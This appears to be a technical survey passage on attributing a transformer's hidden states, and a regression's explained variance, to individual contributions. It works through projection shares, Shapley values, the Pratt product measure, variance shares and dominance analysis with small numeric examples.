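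Shares measured in one model may also not carry over to another. Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, trained six translation models, three of which translated Russian to English and differed only in their random seed. For each term, they recorded its cosine with the hidden state and its norm as a fraction of the hidden state's norm. The product of the two is the projection share. During training, both measures tended to change with overall translation quality, but they were often much less closely related to the quality of individual sentences. The three Russian models also differed a good deal. For the bias term, the rank correlation between changes in cosine and changes in translation quality was 0.10 in one run and 0.41 in another. When the researchers divided the hidden states by where the information came from (the source text, the translation so far, or the biases),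 the three Russian models were not significantly more alike than models trained on different sets of languages.

The reported results don't include the product itself. It could be steadier than its two factors, but there is no reason to expect that.

### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Cirone use the same formula for much smaller parts, the vectors that an attention layer adds up from individual tokens. They call the shares contribution weights. Each contribution is α · u, so its share is a product of three factors:

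share = α × (‖u‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(u, o).

The first is the attention weight, the second is the length of the projected value vector relative to the output, and the third is its alignment with the output. Only the third can be negative. In the example, where the attention weights are already part of A, B and C, the first two factors combine into one:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norm relative to the output | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
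| Cosine with the output | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Projection share | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

A's share is the same whether A comes from an attention weight of 0.5 on (4, 0, 0) or a weight of 0.1 on (20, 0, 0).

The measure has two versions, because o can be the output of one head or of the whole attention layer. In the within-head version, each head's shares add to one over all source tokens, as attention weights do. In the across-head version, the shares add to one over all heads and source tokens, so the sum of a head's shares is its share of the layer's output.

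The within-head and across-head versions can rank tokens differently. Suppose one head adds A and B, and a second head adds C. The first head's output is (3, 3, 0), with a squared norm of 18. Its inner products with A and B are 6 and 12, so the within-head shares are 0.33 for A and 0.67 for B. Across heads, the shares are 0.47 for A and 0.24 for B. B's share falls from twice A's to about half of A's because the second head cancels most of what B adds. The within-head version is suitable for describing a single head, while the across-head version is better for describing what reaches the residual stream.

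Cunningham and Cirone then asked which factors account for the differences among contribution weights. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 32 web texts of up to 512 tokens and sampled five million contributions for each regression. Each regression predicts the across-head share from a single number, the product of some of the factors, multiplied by a constant. These are the fractions of variance explained (R²) for all tokens except the first in the text, with a repeat on grade-school mathematics problems:

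| Factors multiplied together | Web text | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weight | 0.449 | 0.455 |
| Relative norm | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Attention weight × relative norm | 0.579 | 0.587 |
| Attention weight × cosine | 0.834 | 0.863 |
| Relative norm × cosine | 0.021 | 0.026 |

Among these tokens, attention weight alone accounts for less than half of the variation. Adding direction accounts for considerably more of the rest than adding length does. The pattern is very different for the first token.

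These regressions cannot show that the model depends on direction, because they predict a product from its own factors. All three factors together would give an R² of exactly 1 in any network, even one whose output did not depend on its attention layers. If every projected value vector had the same length relative to the output, attention weight times cosine would also give an R² of 1. The results describe how the factors vary in Llama. Direction also has a built-in advantage, because a share can be negative and a regression without the cosine cannot predict the sign. Cunningham and Cirone tested separately, by removing tokens, whether contribution weights identify the tokens that the model relies on.

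The three factors seem to carry different information. The correlations between the logarithms of their absolute values were −0.29 for attention weight and relative norm, 0.15 for attention weight and cosine, and −0.07 for norm and cosine. The average cosine between a projected value vector and the output was only about 0.012, and Cunningham and Cirone infer that the vectors point in roughly random directions relative to the output. That average counts all vectors equally, including those with almost no attention weight. If each cosine is weighted by the length of its contribution, the average is always ‖o‖ / Σ‖c_i‖, which is positive for any nonzero output. In the three-vector example it is 4.12 / 8.48, or 0.49.

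### An average over all orders of adding

The rule of splitting every cross term equally follows from the Shapley value in game theory, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the payoff of a joint project among its players. A player's share is the amount the payoff rises when that player joins, averaged over every possible order of joining.

Here the players are the contributions, and the payoff of a group is the squared norm of its sum. Let p be the sum of the contributions that have joined before c_i. Adding c_i raises the payoff by

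‖p + c_i‖² − ‖p‖² = ‖c_i‖² + 2⟨c_i, p⟩.

Any other contribution c_j comes before c_i in exactly half of the orders, so on average ⟨c_i, p⟩ is half the sum of ⟨c_i, c_j⟩ over the other contributions. The average gain is therefore

‖c_i‖² + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨c_i, c_j⟩ = ⟨c_i, o⟩.

Dividing by ‖o‖² gives the projection share. With three contributions there are six orders, and one can check the result by hand:

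| Order | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 4 | 14 | −1 |
| A, C, B | 4 | −2 | 15 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 10 | −1 |
| B, C, A | 12 | 10 | −5 |
| C, A, B | 8 | −2 | 11 |
| C, B, A | 12 | −6 | 11 |
| Average | 8 | 4 | 5 |

The Shapley value usually takes a lot of computation, because the number of orders in which contributions can be added grows so quickly. Here it takes one inner product per contribution, so it is practical for an attention layer with tens of thousands of contributions.

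*Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016) proves the same identity for the variance of a sum, to divide the risk of an investment portfolio among its assets. The proof uses covariances instead of inner products. Dividing each resulting value by the total variance gives what statisticians call the Pratt index.

Several of their results also hold for vectors. For example, if two contributions are merged, the merged contribution gets the sum of their values. The inner product of B + C with the output is 4 + 5 = 9, and A's share stays the same. Because of this property, one can add the shares of word pieces to get the share of a word, or the shares of tokens to get the share of a sentence. ALTI scores don't have this property, and neither do Shapley values in general.

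The identity depends on squaring the norm. If the payoff is the length of the sum instead of its squared length, the Shapley values in the example are 1.65, 1.17 and 1.30, or 40, 28 and 32 percent of the output's length. The order is the same, but the differences are smaller. Merging B and C would raise A's share from 40 to 47 percent. *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value* (2021) reports that no closed formula is known for dividing a standard deviation in the same way.

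Shapley showed that his value is the only one with four properties that seem fair: the values add up to the total payoff, interchangeable players get the same amount, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and values add when two games are added together. These properties give a reason beyond convenience to use the projection share, if the goal is to divide up squared length. But length has little direct effect on a transformer's later layers, because the normalization before each one removes most of it.

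The table of orders also explains how B can have a positive share although removing it raises the output's squared norm from 17 to 19. When B joins last, it lowers the payoff by 2. When it joins first, it raises the payoff by 10, its own squared norm. The share is based on the average of these two numbers, because the gain is linear in p and p is on average half of everything else:

⟨c_i, o⟩ = ½ (‖c_i‖² + ‖o‖² − ‖o − c_i‖²).

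This rearranges the formula behind the Euclidean version of ALTI and connects all the measures so far. B and C shorten the output, but they get positive shares because they are long enough to outweigh that shortening. A contribution can therefore have a positive projection share and still make the output shorter.

### Large contributions with a share of zero

If two contributions are (0, 3) and (4, −3), their sum is (4, 0). Projection onto this sum gives the first a share of zero and the second a share of one. But deleting the first moves the output by three quarters of its original length and turns it by about 37 degrees.

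The share of zero correctly reflects that the output contains nothing in the direction of (0, 3), but it is a misleading estimate of the effect of removing that contribution, because the −3 in the other contribution would no longer be cancelled. Any nonzero contribution with a share of zero is at right angles to the output, so other contributions must cancel it. An attention head could therefore completely erase something from the hidden state and still have a share of zero.

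A large share does not make a part necessary. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. Its method, UNPACK, starts with the model's score for a word and traces credit back through the network to the input tokens. In the test sentences, one of two names occurs twice and the model has to supply the other. Chen and colleagues traced the credit behind the heads that suppress the repeated name. A head that detects repeated words had 4.4 percent of this credit, which fell to 0.2 percent in similar sentences without a repeated name. A head in the first layer had about 14 percent in both cases. They suggest that such heads act like a bias term, contributing to every text whatever the task. UNPACK computes credit over many steps, but the same caution applies to shares computed from a single projection.

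### When the output nearly vanishes

A share can be no larger than ‖c_i‖ / ‖o‖. This limit is useful when the output is long, but not when the output is close to zero. For example, 10 and −9.9 add up to 0.1, so their shares are 100 and −99. Changing −9.9 to −9.8, a difference of about one percent, roughly halves both shares, to 50 and −49. If the output is exactly zero, every inner product with it is also zero, and the shares are undefined.

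This is a serious problem for UNPACK because it multiplies shares over many steps, so a few steps with nearly complete cancellation could make the credit on some paths enormous. At the first step, it projects onto a direction tied to the predicted word. At later steps, it divides an MLP's credit among its neurons by projecting onto the MLP's output. It divides a head's credit among its source tokens by projecting onto the output of the whole attention layer and then rescaling within the head, so in the two-head example A would get 0.67 and B 0.33.

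To prevent this, Chen and colleagues put a floor under the denominator. If r_1, ..., r_n are the inner products, UNPACK divides each of them by

sign(Σ r_i) · max(|Σ r_i|, β · Σ |r_i|), with β = 0.8.

When cancellation is mild, the first term in the maximum is larger and the result is the ordinary share. When cancellation is heavy, the second term is larger, and the absolute values of the shares cannot add up to more than 1/β, or 1.25. For example, the shares for 10 and −9.9 become 0.63 and −0.62 instead of 100 and −99.

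When the floor applies, the shares no longer add up to one. In this case they add up to 0.006, so more than 99 percent of the credit is lost at that step. The floor can apply even when the output is far from zero. With β at 0.8, it takes effect as soon as the negative inner products total more than a ninth of the positive ones in magnitude.

Chen and colleagues tried different values of β on 15 short texts. They zeroed the input token embeddings one after another, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up, and compared how quickly the model's prediction deteriorated. Without a floor, the scores gave the right order for 53 percent of the texts, about the same as chance. With β from 0.2 to 2, the scores gave the right order for all 15.

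Fifteen texts are enough to show that the unprotected version fails, but too few to choose among the other settings. When β is 1 or above, the floor always determines the denominator, so UNPACK never uses the true sum. The ranking still passed the test, so this kind of test can check whether the tokens are in a sensible order, but not whether their shares are the right size.

### Absolute values and constant parts

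A token with a share of −0.3 probably matters more than one with a share of 0.01, but it would rank lower in a list sorted by share. In their removal experiments, Cunningham and Cirone therefore rank tokens by the absolute value of their shares. To measure how concentrated the contributions are, they rescale the absolute values to add to one and compute the entropy, which is lower when a few tokens dominate. In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first token, the average entropy was 2.61 for attention weights, 2.58 for norm-weighted attention and 2.27 for contribution weights.

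Taking absolute values means the projection shares no longer add up to the whole, which was their main advantage. For example, the numbers 3 and −2 sum to 1, so their shares are 3 and −2. Their absolute shares add up to 5, and rescaling them gives 60 and 40 percent. If both numbers belong to the same word, adding them first gives the word a share of 1. The result again depends on how finely one divides the output, and it is no longer clear what it means to say that a token supplied 40 percent of it. To find the tokens whose deletion would move the output furthest, one can use the norm, which measures this directly.

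The net and absolute totals can differ greatly. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) counted the individual neurons and attention channels that account for a single prediction, using their signed contributions to the model's score for a word. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted word added up to a median of seven times the net total. A prediction depends on 3,000 to 200,000 components when contributions are measured as a fraction of the absolute total, but only dozens when they are measured as a fraction of the net total. In the model Oskin studied most closely, 53 components made up 90 percent of the net total.

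Oskin considers the smaller number correct and regards most of the opposing contributions as a side effect of how the network organizes its hidden state. But if the negative contributions total seven times the net, the positive ones total eight times the net, so a set of components can reach 90 percent of the net while leaving out most of the positive contributions. The smaller number is meaningful only if the remaining contributions cancel and continue to cancel, which only an experiment can show.

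A final weakness is that the inner product, like the Euclidean norm, gives extra weight to the few very large coordinates of a hidden state. A contribution that supplied only such a coordinate, with the same value for every token, would have a large share of every hidden state even though it didn't help distinguish tokens. BERT's biases are a milder case. When Mickus and colleagues trained a classifier to guess masked words from the bias term alone, it was right only 9.7 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for always guessing "the".

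## Variance share: the covariance of a part with the whole

The projection share describes a single output. Measuring what each contribution adds to the differences between hidden states requires comparing many hidden states. Statisticians face a similar problem when they predict an outcome from several correlated variables and want to know how much each one explains. *Using Explained Variance Allocation to analyse Importance of Predictors* (Wallard, 2015) dates the discussion of this problem to at least 1936, and it is still going on.

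### Why explained variance does not split

A linear regression predicts an outcome y from several predictors x_1, ..., x_p. It multiplies each predictor by a coefficient b_j, adds the products and a constant, and chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. R² is the variance of these predictions divided by the variance of the outcome, where variance means the average squared deviation from the mean. *Decomposing the Coefficient of Determination in Multiple Regression* gives an example in which three predictors together have an R² of 45 percent, and many people would be tempted to attribute 25 points to the first, 15 to the second and 5 to the third.

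Suppose the size of a house explains 50 percent of the variation in prices, the number of rooms explains 45 percent, and the two together explain 55 percent. Adding the number of rooms to a regression on size raises R² by 5 points, and adding size to a regression on rooms raises it by 10. Either variable can explain the other 40 points, because larger houses tend to have more rooms.

The variance of the predictions ŷ has the same structure:

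var(ŷ) = Σ b_j² var(x_j) + 2 Σ b_i b_j cov(x_i, x_j).

The second sum runs over all pairs, and cov stands for covariance, the average product of two variables' deviations from their means. *Decomposition of Explained Variation in the Linear Mixed Model* (Schreck and Wiesenfarth, 2022) calls the two kinds of term direct and joint contributions. If the predictors are uncorrelated, the joint terms are zero and the explained variance splits in one obvious way. Otherwise, the split is not obvious, as Grömping (2007) points out in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*.

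This is the formula for the squared norm of a sum in another notation. A variable's deviations from its mean, one for each observation, form a vector. The covariance of two variables is the inner product of their vectors divided by the number of observations, and their correlation is the cosine of the angle between the vectors.

### Three simple measures

Let a, b and c be three numbers that vary from token to token, with variances 4, 10 and 11. The covariance is 2 between a and b, 2 between a and c, and −8 between b and c. These values are the inner products of A, B and C in the three-vector example. The sum y = a + b + c has variance 17. In a regression of y on a, b and c, every coefficient is 1 and R² is 100 percent.

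Wallard describes three simple ways to score a predictor. The first is the R² when it enters the regression first, which equals its squared correlation with the outcome. The second is the increase in R² when it enters last, after all the others. The third is the square of its standardized coefficient, the coefficient it would have if every variable had a variance of one.

| | a | b | c | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
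| Entered first | 94.1% | 9.4% | 13.4% | 116.9% |
| Entered last | 4.6% | 5.3% | 5.9% | 15.8% |
| Squared standardized coefficient | 23.5% | 58.8% | 64.7% | 147.1% |

None of the rows adds up to 100 percent, and the order of the variables differs between rows. The variable a has by far the largest value when it enters first and the smallest on the other two measures.

Alone, a explains 94 percent of the variance of the sum because it also carries information about b and c. Most of b and c cancels, and their sum has a correlation of 0.89 with a, so knowing a lets one predict most of the rest. This is sensible to measure in some cases. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) studies composite indicators, which, like hidden states, are weighted sums by construction. It scores each component by the expected fraction of the variance that would disappear if that component were fixed, which for linear relationships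 is its squared correlation with the sum. Here, fixing a means learning its value and updating one's expectations about b and c. If one instead held a constant and let b and c vary as before, the variance of the sum would fall from 17 to 5, or by 71 percent rather than 94.

When a enters last, it adds little because b and c already predict 80 percent of its variance. Two nearly identical predictors would each add almost nothing when entered last, however much the outcome depended on them. Thomas, Zhu and colleagues (2008), in *On Measuring the Relative Importance of Explanatory Variables in a Logistic Regression*, object that these gains aren't comparable, because the gain from a is relative to b and c, while the gain from b is relative to a and c. For hidden states, a further problem is that refitting the regression without a predictor changes the other coefficients to compensate, whereas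 a transformer that loses a contribution doesn't rescale the remaining ones in this way.

The squared standardized coefficient equals b_j² var(x_j) / var(y), so it contains only the direct term. In the example, it is the variance of each part divided by the variance of the sum. It is the counterpart of the squared norm and has the same weakness, since it gives b and c high scores for variation that cancels. In an ordinary regression, the coefficients are also estimates, and Shabuz and Garthwaite (2019) warn in *Contribution of individual variables to the regression sum of squares* that strong correlation among the predictors can inflate the coefficients or change their signs.

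### The product measure

The scores add up to R² only if we divide the joint terms among the variables. According to Schreck and Wiesenfarth, Engelhart may have been the first to propose a way to do this, splitting each joint term between its two variables in proportion to their direct contributions. In the example, this gives a 36.5 percent, b 30.8 percent and c 32.7 percent. But treating the sum of b and c as a single variable raises a's share to 44 percent.

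Hoffman proposed in 1960 to multiply each predictor's standardized coefficient by its correlation with the outcome. This rule gives each variable half of every joint term that involves it. Pratt defended it in 1987, and it is now called the product measure, Pratt index or Hoffman-Pratt measure. For the house prices, it gives 33 points to size and 22 to the number of rooms.

The link to hidden states becomes clear when one writes out the two factors, with sd for the standard deviation, the square root of the variance:

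(b_j · sd(x_j) / sd(y)) × (cov(x_j, y) / (sd(x_j) · sd(y))) = cov(b_j x_j, y) / var(y).

The standard deviation of x_j cancels, and what remains is the covariance of one term of the regression equation with the outcome, divided by the outcome's variance. If the outcome is a sum of contributions, every coefficient is one and there is no error. The product measure is then

variance share of c_i = cov(c_i, o) / var(o).

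The variance share is the projection share with the means removed. In the example, the variance shares of A, B and C are 47, 24 and 29 percent, the same as their projection shares. They add up to R², which is 100 percent here.

Thomas, Hughes and Zumbo (1998), in *On Variable Importance in Linear Regression*, arrived at the same geometry through statistics. They treated each term b_j x_j as a vector with one entry per observation, projected it onto the vector of fitted outcomes, and used the signed length of the projection as the predictor's importance. In 2022, Mickus and colleagues applied essentially the same construction to BERT, with the entries of a hidden state in place of the observations.

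### Pratt's conditions

Pratt justified the product measure by listing conditions that a measure of importance should satisfy and proving that only this one satisfies them all. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, goes through most of them:

- Importance depends only on the means, variances and covariances of the variables.
- Changing the units or the zero point of a variable doesn't change its importance.
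- Adding a variable that is pure noise, independent of everything else, doesn't change the relative importance of the others.
- Suppose several variables have equal effects and are equally correlated with each other. If one adds m of them into one variable and the remaining n into another, the importance of the two sums is in the ratio m to n.
- Replacing a group of variables with an equal number of combinations that carry the same information, such as the sum and difference of two variables, doesn't change the importance of the group.

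Most measures satisfy the first three, but only the product measure satisfies the last two. Grömping rejects both of these. She finds the fourth plausible only if the variables are uncorrelated, because otherwise the covariance between the two sums should affect the division. She argues against the fifth because rewriting a group also changes how its members covary with variables outside it, so the group's share might reasonably change.

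These objections have less force when the variables are parts of a known sum. Take five attention heads whose outputs all have variance 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.5. The heads are interchangeable, so each should get a fifth of the output, and a group of two should get 40 percent against 60 for the other three. Squared standardized coefficients would instead put the two groups in the ratio 1 to 2. As for the fifth condition, replacing b and c with their sum and difference turns y into a + (b + c) + 0 · (b − c). The pair's variance share stays at 9/17, as it should, because the pair still adds the same numbers to y and only its description has changed.

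### Averaging over hidden states

A hidden state has thousands of entries, so the covariance has to become an inner product. Over a dataset of tokens t, let c̄_i be the average of contribution c_i and ō the average output. Then

variance share of c_i = Σ_t ⟨c_i(t) − c̄_i, o(t) − ō⟩ / Σ_t ‖o(t) − ō‖².

The variance share equals the average of the shares computed separately for each entry, weighted by the entry's variance. Entries that vary a lot therefore count for more than entries that hardly vary.

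Subtracting the averages can reduce a contribution's share from nearly 1 to 0. Suppose one contribution is always (5, 0), and another is (0, 1) for half of the tokens and (0, −1) for the rest. The output is (5, 1) or (5, −1), so its squared norm is always 26 and its inner product with (5, 0) is always 25. The constant contribution therefore has a projection share of 25/26, or about 0.96. Its variance share is 0 because it never deviates from its average, and the smaller contribution accounts for all of the variation.

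More generally, the projection share combines two quantities. If one adds up the inner products ⟨c_i, o⟩ over the dataset and divides by the sum of the squared norms ‖o‖², the result is

w · ⟨c̄_i, ō⟩ / ‖ō‖² + (1 − w) · (variance share of c_i),

where w is the squared norm of the average output divided by the average squared norm of the outputs. The first part is the contribution's share of the average hidden state. In the example w is 25/26, so the projection share is almost entirely about the average.

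In real transformers w can also be large, because hidden states tend to point in similar directions. If all the outputs have the same length, w equals their average cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel report 0.623 for GPT-2, for tokens after the first position. At that value, about 62 percent of the weight in the projection share would fall on the average hidden state and 38 percent on differences between tokens. Cunningham and Cirone's contribution weights include both parts, because they are uncentred and refer to one destination token at a time.

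Statisticians similarly distinguish level importance, a predictor's coefficient times its mean, from dispersion importance, its part in the variation. Grömping, who attributes these terms to Achen, thinks the choice between level importance and a division of the variance depends on the research question. The two measures would differ greatly for BERT's biases, whose variance share is probably close to zero. It need not be exactly zero, because the normalization divides the biases by a different number for each token.

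The variance share depends on which hidden states one compares. Suppose that a contribution is (5, 0) in English texts and (−5, 0) in French texts. Among English texts alone, its variance share is 0. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, the contribution averages (0, 0) and its variance share is 0.96. Outliers also affect the variance share. If one token in a hundred lies at a distance of 100 from all the others, it alone adds a variance of 99, which may exceed the variance among the rest. The first token of a text can be such an outlier, so excluding it may change the results substantially.

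### Two paths that cancel to a constant

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a case where looking at contributions separately was misleading. Their model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with 4,096 features, which are learned units that each ideally respond to one recognizable pattern. One feature is strongly active only on line breaks, mostly within blocks of declarations in code.

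Information about position reaches this feature through two inputs, and changes in one largely offset changes in the other. One input comes directly from the current token, and the other comes through attention, which brings in the positions of earlier tokens. The feature's largest positive direct weights come from the token's position, which on its own suggests that the feature depends on position. Turner and colleagues measured both inputs at every position of 271 texts: the 31 with the strongest activations, 120 others where the feature was active, and 120 random ones. A straight line relating the two inputs had a slope of −0.993 and an r² of 0.912, so their sum was roughly constant. At its largest, the sum was only about 30 percent of the level needed to activate the feature.

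These figures imply that the sum of the two inputs has only about 9 percent of the variance of either input alone. If the feature's remaining input varies about as much as one of these two and independently of both, squared standardized coefficients would give all three inputs similar scores, 90 to 100 percent each. The variance shares would be about 91 percent for the remaining input, 8 percent for one position input and 1 percent for the other, correctly showing that position hardly matters.

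The difference between 8 and 1 percent means little. The two position inputs vary by nearly the same amount and almost cancel, and the one that varies slightly more gets almost all of the small remainder. In such cases, it is safer to add the contributions together and report a single share.

### Negative shares and suppressors

The main objection to the product measure in statistics is that it can be negative. Suppose a physics test has long written questions, so the score is the sum of physics knowledge and reading speed. Both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.2. Subtracting reading speed from the test score recovers a student's physics knowledge. The test score alone explains 60 percent of the variance in knowledge, reading speed alone explains 4 percent, and the two together explain all of it. Including reading speed therefore raises R² by 40 points, yet its share under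 the product measure is −20 percent, while the test score's share is 120 percent.

If the correlation between knowledge and reading speed were zero, reading speed would get a share of zero, even though adding it would raise R² from 50 to 100 percent. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. It has little or no correlation with the outcome but a substantial coefficient, because it improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another predictor. Nathans, Oswald and Nimon (2012), in *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression*, suggest using the product measure to detect suppressors, since a near-zero or slightly negative share can be a sign of one. They also advise against using the measure when it gives large negative values, which they consider meaningless as parts of R².

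In 2007 Grömping called non-negative shares indispensable and rejected the product measure because it can produce negative ones, in agreement with Darlington, Bring, and Johnson and LeBreton. In 2015 she also objected that the measure can give a zero share to a predictor with a nonzero coefficient, which is the problem with suppressors. *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (2010) lists two "severe defects" of the measure: it can be negative, and its relationship to the original regression equation is unclear. The second criticism seems mistaken, since the measure is the covariance between one term of that equation and the outcome.

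Pratt said that a negative value doesn't mean negative importance. His derivation applies only when all the products are positive, and he considered the regression too complex for a single measure otherwise. Thomas, Hughes and Zumbo argued in 1998 that large negative shares can result from strong correlations among the predictors, which make the estimated coefficients unreliable. In one of their examples, a share close to −1 became a small positive number after they used ridge regression, which keeps coefficients from growing too large. Schreck and Wiesenfarth defend some negative shares as accurate, because a variable that is strongly negatively correlated with others can reduce the variance of the outcome.

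Schreck and Wiesenfarth's defence is the relevant one for hidden states. The coefficients of a transformer's sum are all exactly one, so a large negative share can't be due to a badly estimated coefficient. It means that the contribution's covariances with the others are together negative and outweigh its own variance. Removing that contribution and leaving the others unchanged would make the output vary more. In the physics example, removing the term for reading speed raises the variance from 1 to 2.4. A measure that could never be negative would not show that this term reduces the variance of the sum.

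Pratt's proof does not cover hidden states with negative shares. The Shapley value argument that Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues made for variances is a better foundation because it holds whatever the signs of the shares. The critics' objection about suppressors is still valid if the shares are meant to measure how useful a variable is. For example, reading speed is essential for the prediction, but its share of −20 percent does not show this, however it is interpreted.

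A predictor can also have a share of zero because its coefficient is zero, and statisticians disagree about whether that is right. Grömping gives an example in which x_1 affects the outcome only through x_2 and x_3. With those two in the regression, x_1 has a coefficient of zero, but changing x_1 would still change the outcome. The same regression equation can also arise when x_2 influences x_1 and x_1 has no effect, and the covariances cannot distinguish the two cases. Like x_1 in the first case, an early layer of a transformer can have a small share of the final hidden state and a large influence on the layers that supply the rest.

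### Doubts about relative importance

Some statisticians consider it misguided to divide a combined effect among variables. Harding (2007), in a mailing-list discussion, quoted E. J. Williams, who dismissed such attempts unless the variables are orthogonal. Williams thought the only realistic interpretation of a regression was generally that the variables have a combined effect on the outcome. Nathans and colleagues are less critical, but they think the term "variable importance" has no meaning until one names a specific measure, and they recommend reporting several. Achen defined dispersion importance but, according to Grömping, thought that researchers were not usually interested in it.

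Such measures have nevertheless long been in demand in many fields. Kruskal and Majors surveyed their use in 1989 by sampling articles from fields including chemistry, banking, genetics and law. Grömping's example shows how much the results can depend on the choice of measure. She used five variables to explain fertility in 182 Swiss provinces. Except for one method whose results depend on the order of the variables, every measure ranked education first, and most ranked army examination results second, but the size of the second share varied greatly. The product measure gave education a large share and the examination a much smaller one, while averaging the gains in R² over all orders shifted much of education's share to the examination.

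Grömping concludes that no measure has a convincing theoretical basis, but that some are still useful for a crude assessment when there is no good theory of the subject. Thomas, Kwan and Zumbo (2018), in *In defense of Pratt's variable importance axioms*, reply that Pratt's measure is the exception, because it is the only one she reviewed with both a theoretical definition of importance and a simple method of estimation. Firth, in *some unpublished or hard-to-find papers*, describes Pratt's paper as probably the clearest thinking in a bibliography on variable importance that he compiled in 1998.

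Both sides mostly consider observational data, where nobody knows the true coefficients and experiments are often impossible. With a transformer, researchers know how every contribution enters the sum, and they can change a contribution and rerun the rest of the network.

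## Dominance weights: averaging over every subset

How much a predictor adds to R² depends on which other predictors are already in the regression. In the previous section's example, the variable a explained 94 percent of the outcome when it entered first and added less than 5 percent when it entered last. General dominance averages these gains over every subset of the other predictors. The resulting shares add up to R². They are also never negative on the data used to fit the coefficients, which is the main reason many statisticians prefer general dominance to the product measure.

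### One measure with several inventors

Lindeman, Merenda and Gold described the method in a 1980 textbook. They entered the predictors one at a time, recorded each gain in R², repeated this for every possible order and averaged the results. Few people used it at first. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, suspect that it required too much computation for the time. Kruskal made the idea better known in 1987, although he mainly favoured a variant whose values do not add up to R². In *Dominance Analysis* (1993), Budescu arrived at the same averages by comparing pairs of predictors. Lipovetsky and Conklin reinvented the method in 2001 as an application of the Shapley value, a connection Stufken had pointed out in 1992. The same measure is therefore called LMG, general dominance and Shapley regression.

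For n predictors, the formula is

general dominance of i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( R²(S and i) − R²(S) ).

The sum runs over all subsets S of the other predictors, |S| is the number of predictors in S, and k! means 1 · 2 · … · k. The factor in square brackets is the fraction of all orderings of the predictors in which exactly the members of S come before predictor i.

Grömping gives an equivalent procedure, which she credits to Christensen. It averages the gains separately for each size of S, from 0 to n − 1, then averages these n results. *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (Bell, Devanathan and Boyd, 2023) describes Budescu's weights as different from Shapley's, but Grömping says that the two methods assign the same shares. Averaging by size supports her, because it gives each subset a weight of 1/n divided by the number of subsets of that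 size, which equals the factor in the formula.

With two predictors, a predictor's dominance weight is the average of what it explains when entered first and what it adds when entered last. In the house-price example, size explains 50 percent of the variance alone and adds 10 points after the number of rooms, so it gets 30 points. The number of rooms explains 45 percent alone and adds 5 points after size, so it gets 25. The product measure gave 33 points to size and 22 to the number of rooms.

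### The three vectors

To apply this to a single hidden state, we can treat its coordinates as observations. In the three-vector example, the outcome o has the values 4, 0 and 1, and the predictor A has 2, 0 and 0. The regression has no constant term, so the baseline is a prediction of zero. R² is the squared norm of the best approximation divided by the squared norm of o, which is 17. Bell and colleagues use the same uncentred R².

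The best multiple of A is 2A = (4, 0, 0), so A alone explains 16 of the 17. B alone explains ⟨B, o⟩² / ‖B‖² = 16/10 = 1.6, and C alone explains 25/11, or 2.27. Among the pairs, A and B explain 16, A and C explain 16.1, and B and C explain 16.22. The gains follow by subtraction:

| Already in the regression | A adds | B adds | C adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 16 | 1.60 | 2.27 |
| A | | 0 | 0.10 |
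| B | 14.40 | | 14.62 |
| C | 13.83 | 13.94 | |
| Both others | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

A's averages by subset size are 16, 14.11 and 0.78, with a mean of 10.30. The means for B and C are 3.16 and 3.54. Dividing each mean by 17 gives general dominance shares of 60.6 percent for A, 18.6 percent for B and 20.8 percent for C. The variables a, b and c from the previous section have the same shares because their covariances equal the inner products of A, B and C.

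B and C each predict the output poorly alone but well together. Their best combination is about 1.83B + 1.78C = (3.61, 0.13, 1.78), which explains 95 percent of the output. B cancels most of C's second entry, so the rest of C can help predict the output.

### Complete, conditional and general dominance

Budescu defined dominance as a relation between two predictors, and an average can conceal a good deal about such a relation. Azen (2000), in *Inference for Predictor Comparisons*, distinguishes three levels, depending on which subsets one compares. Azen called them complete, average and global dominance. Software such as RDocumentation's *dominanceanalysis* now uses the names complete, conditional and general:

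- Predictor i completely dominates j if i adds more than j to every subset that contains neither of them.
- Predictor i conditionally dominates j if i has the larger average gain at every subset size.
- Predictor i generally dominates j if i has the larger overall average.

Complete dominance implies conditional dominance, which implies general dominance. The second implication follows directly from the definitions. The first needs more care, because the averages for each subset size also include cases where j is already present when i is added, and cases where i is already present when j is added. If adding i to S explains more than adding j to S, then i also adds more to S and j than j adds to S and i, because both additions end at the same total and the first starts from a lower one.

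In the example, C completely dominates B, since it adds more to the empty set (2.27 against 1.60) and more to A (0.10 against 0). A generally dominates both by a wide margin but completely dominates neither, because B adds more than A once C is present (13.94 against 13.83), and C adds more than A once B is present (14.62 against 14.40). A does not conditionally dominate either one, because its gain from entering last is the smallest of the three.

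This shows that A is replaceable, which the single figure of 60.6 percent does not show. However, checking one pair for complete dominance takes 2^(n−2) comparisons, and many pairs will remain undecided. Grömping advises against the most detailed form of the analysis because she thinks the effort is better spent improving the model than adding detail to an inherently crude measure of importance. For a transformer, the model is already known exactly, so that effort could go into experiments.

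### Feldman's proportional variant

In 2005, Feldman proposed a weighted version of the average, the proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD). It uses the same gains and orders but gives some orders much more weight. For each order, PMVD takes the explained variance still missing after each entry except the last, multiplies these amounts and takes the reciprocal. It then divides each result by the total over all orders so that the weights add up to one.

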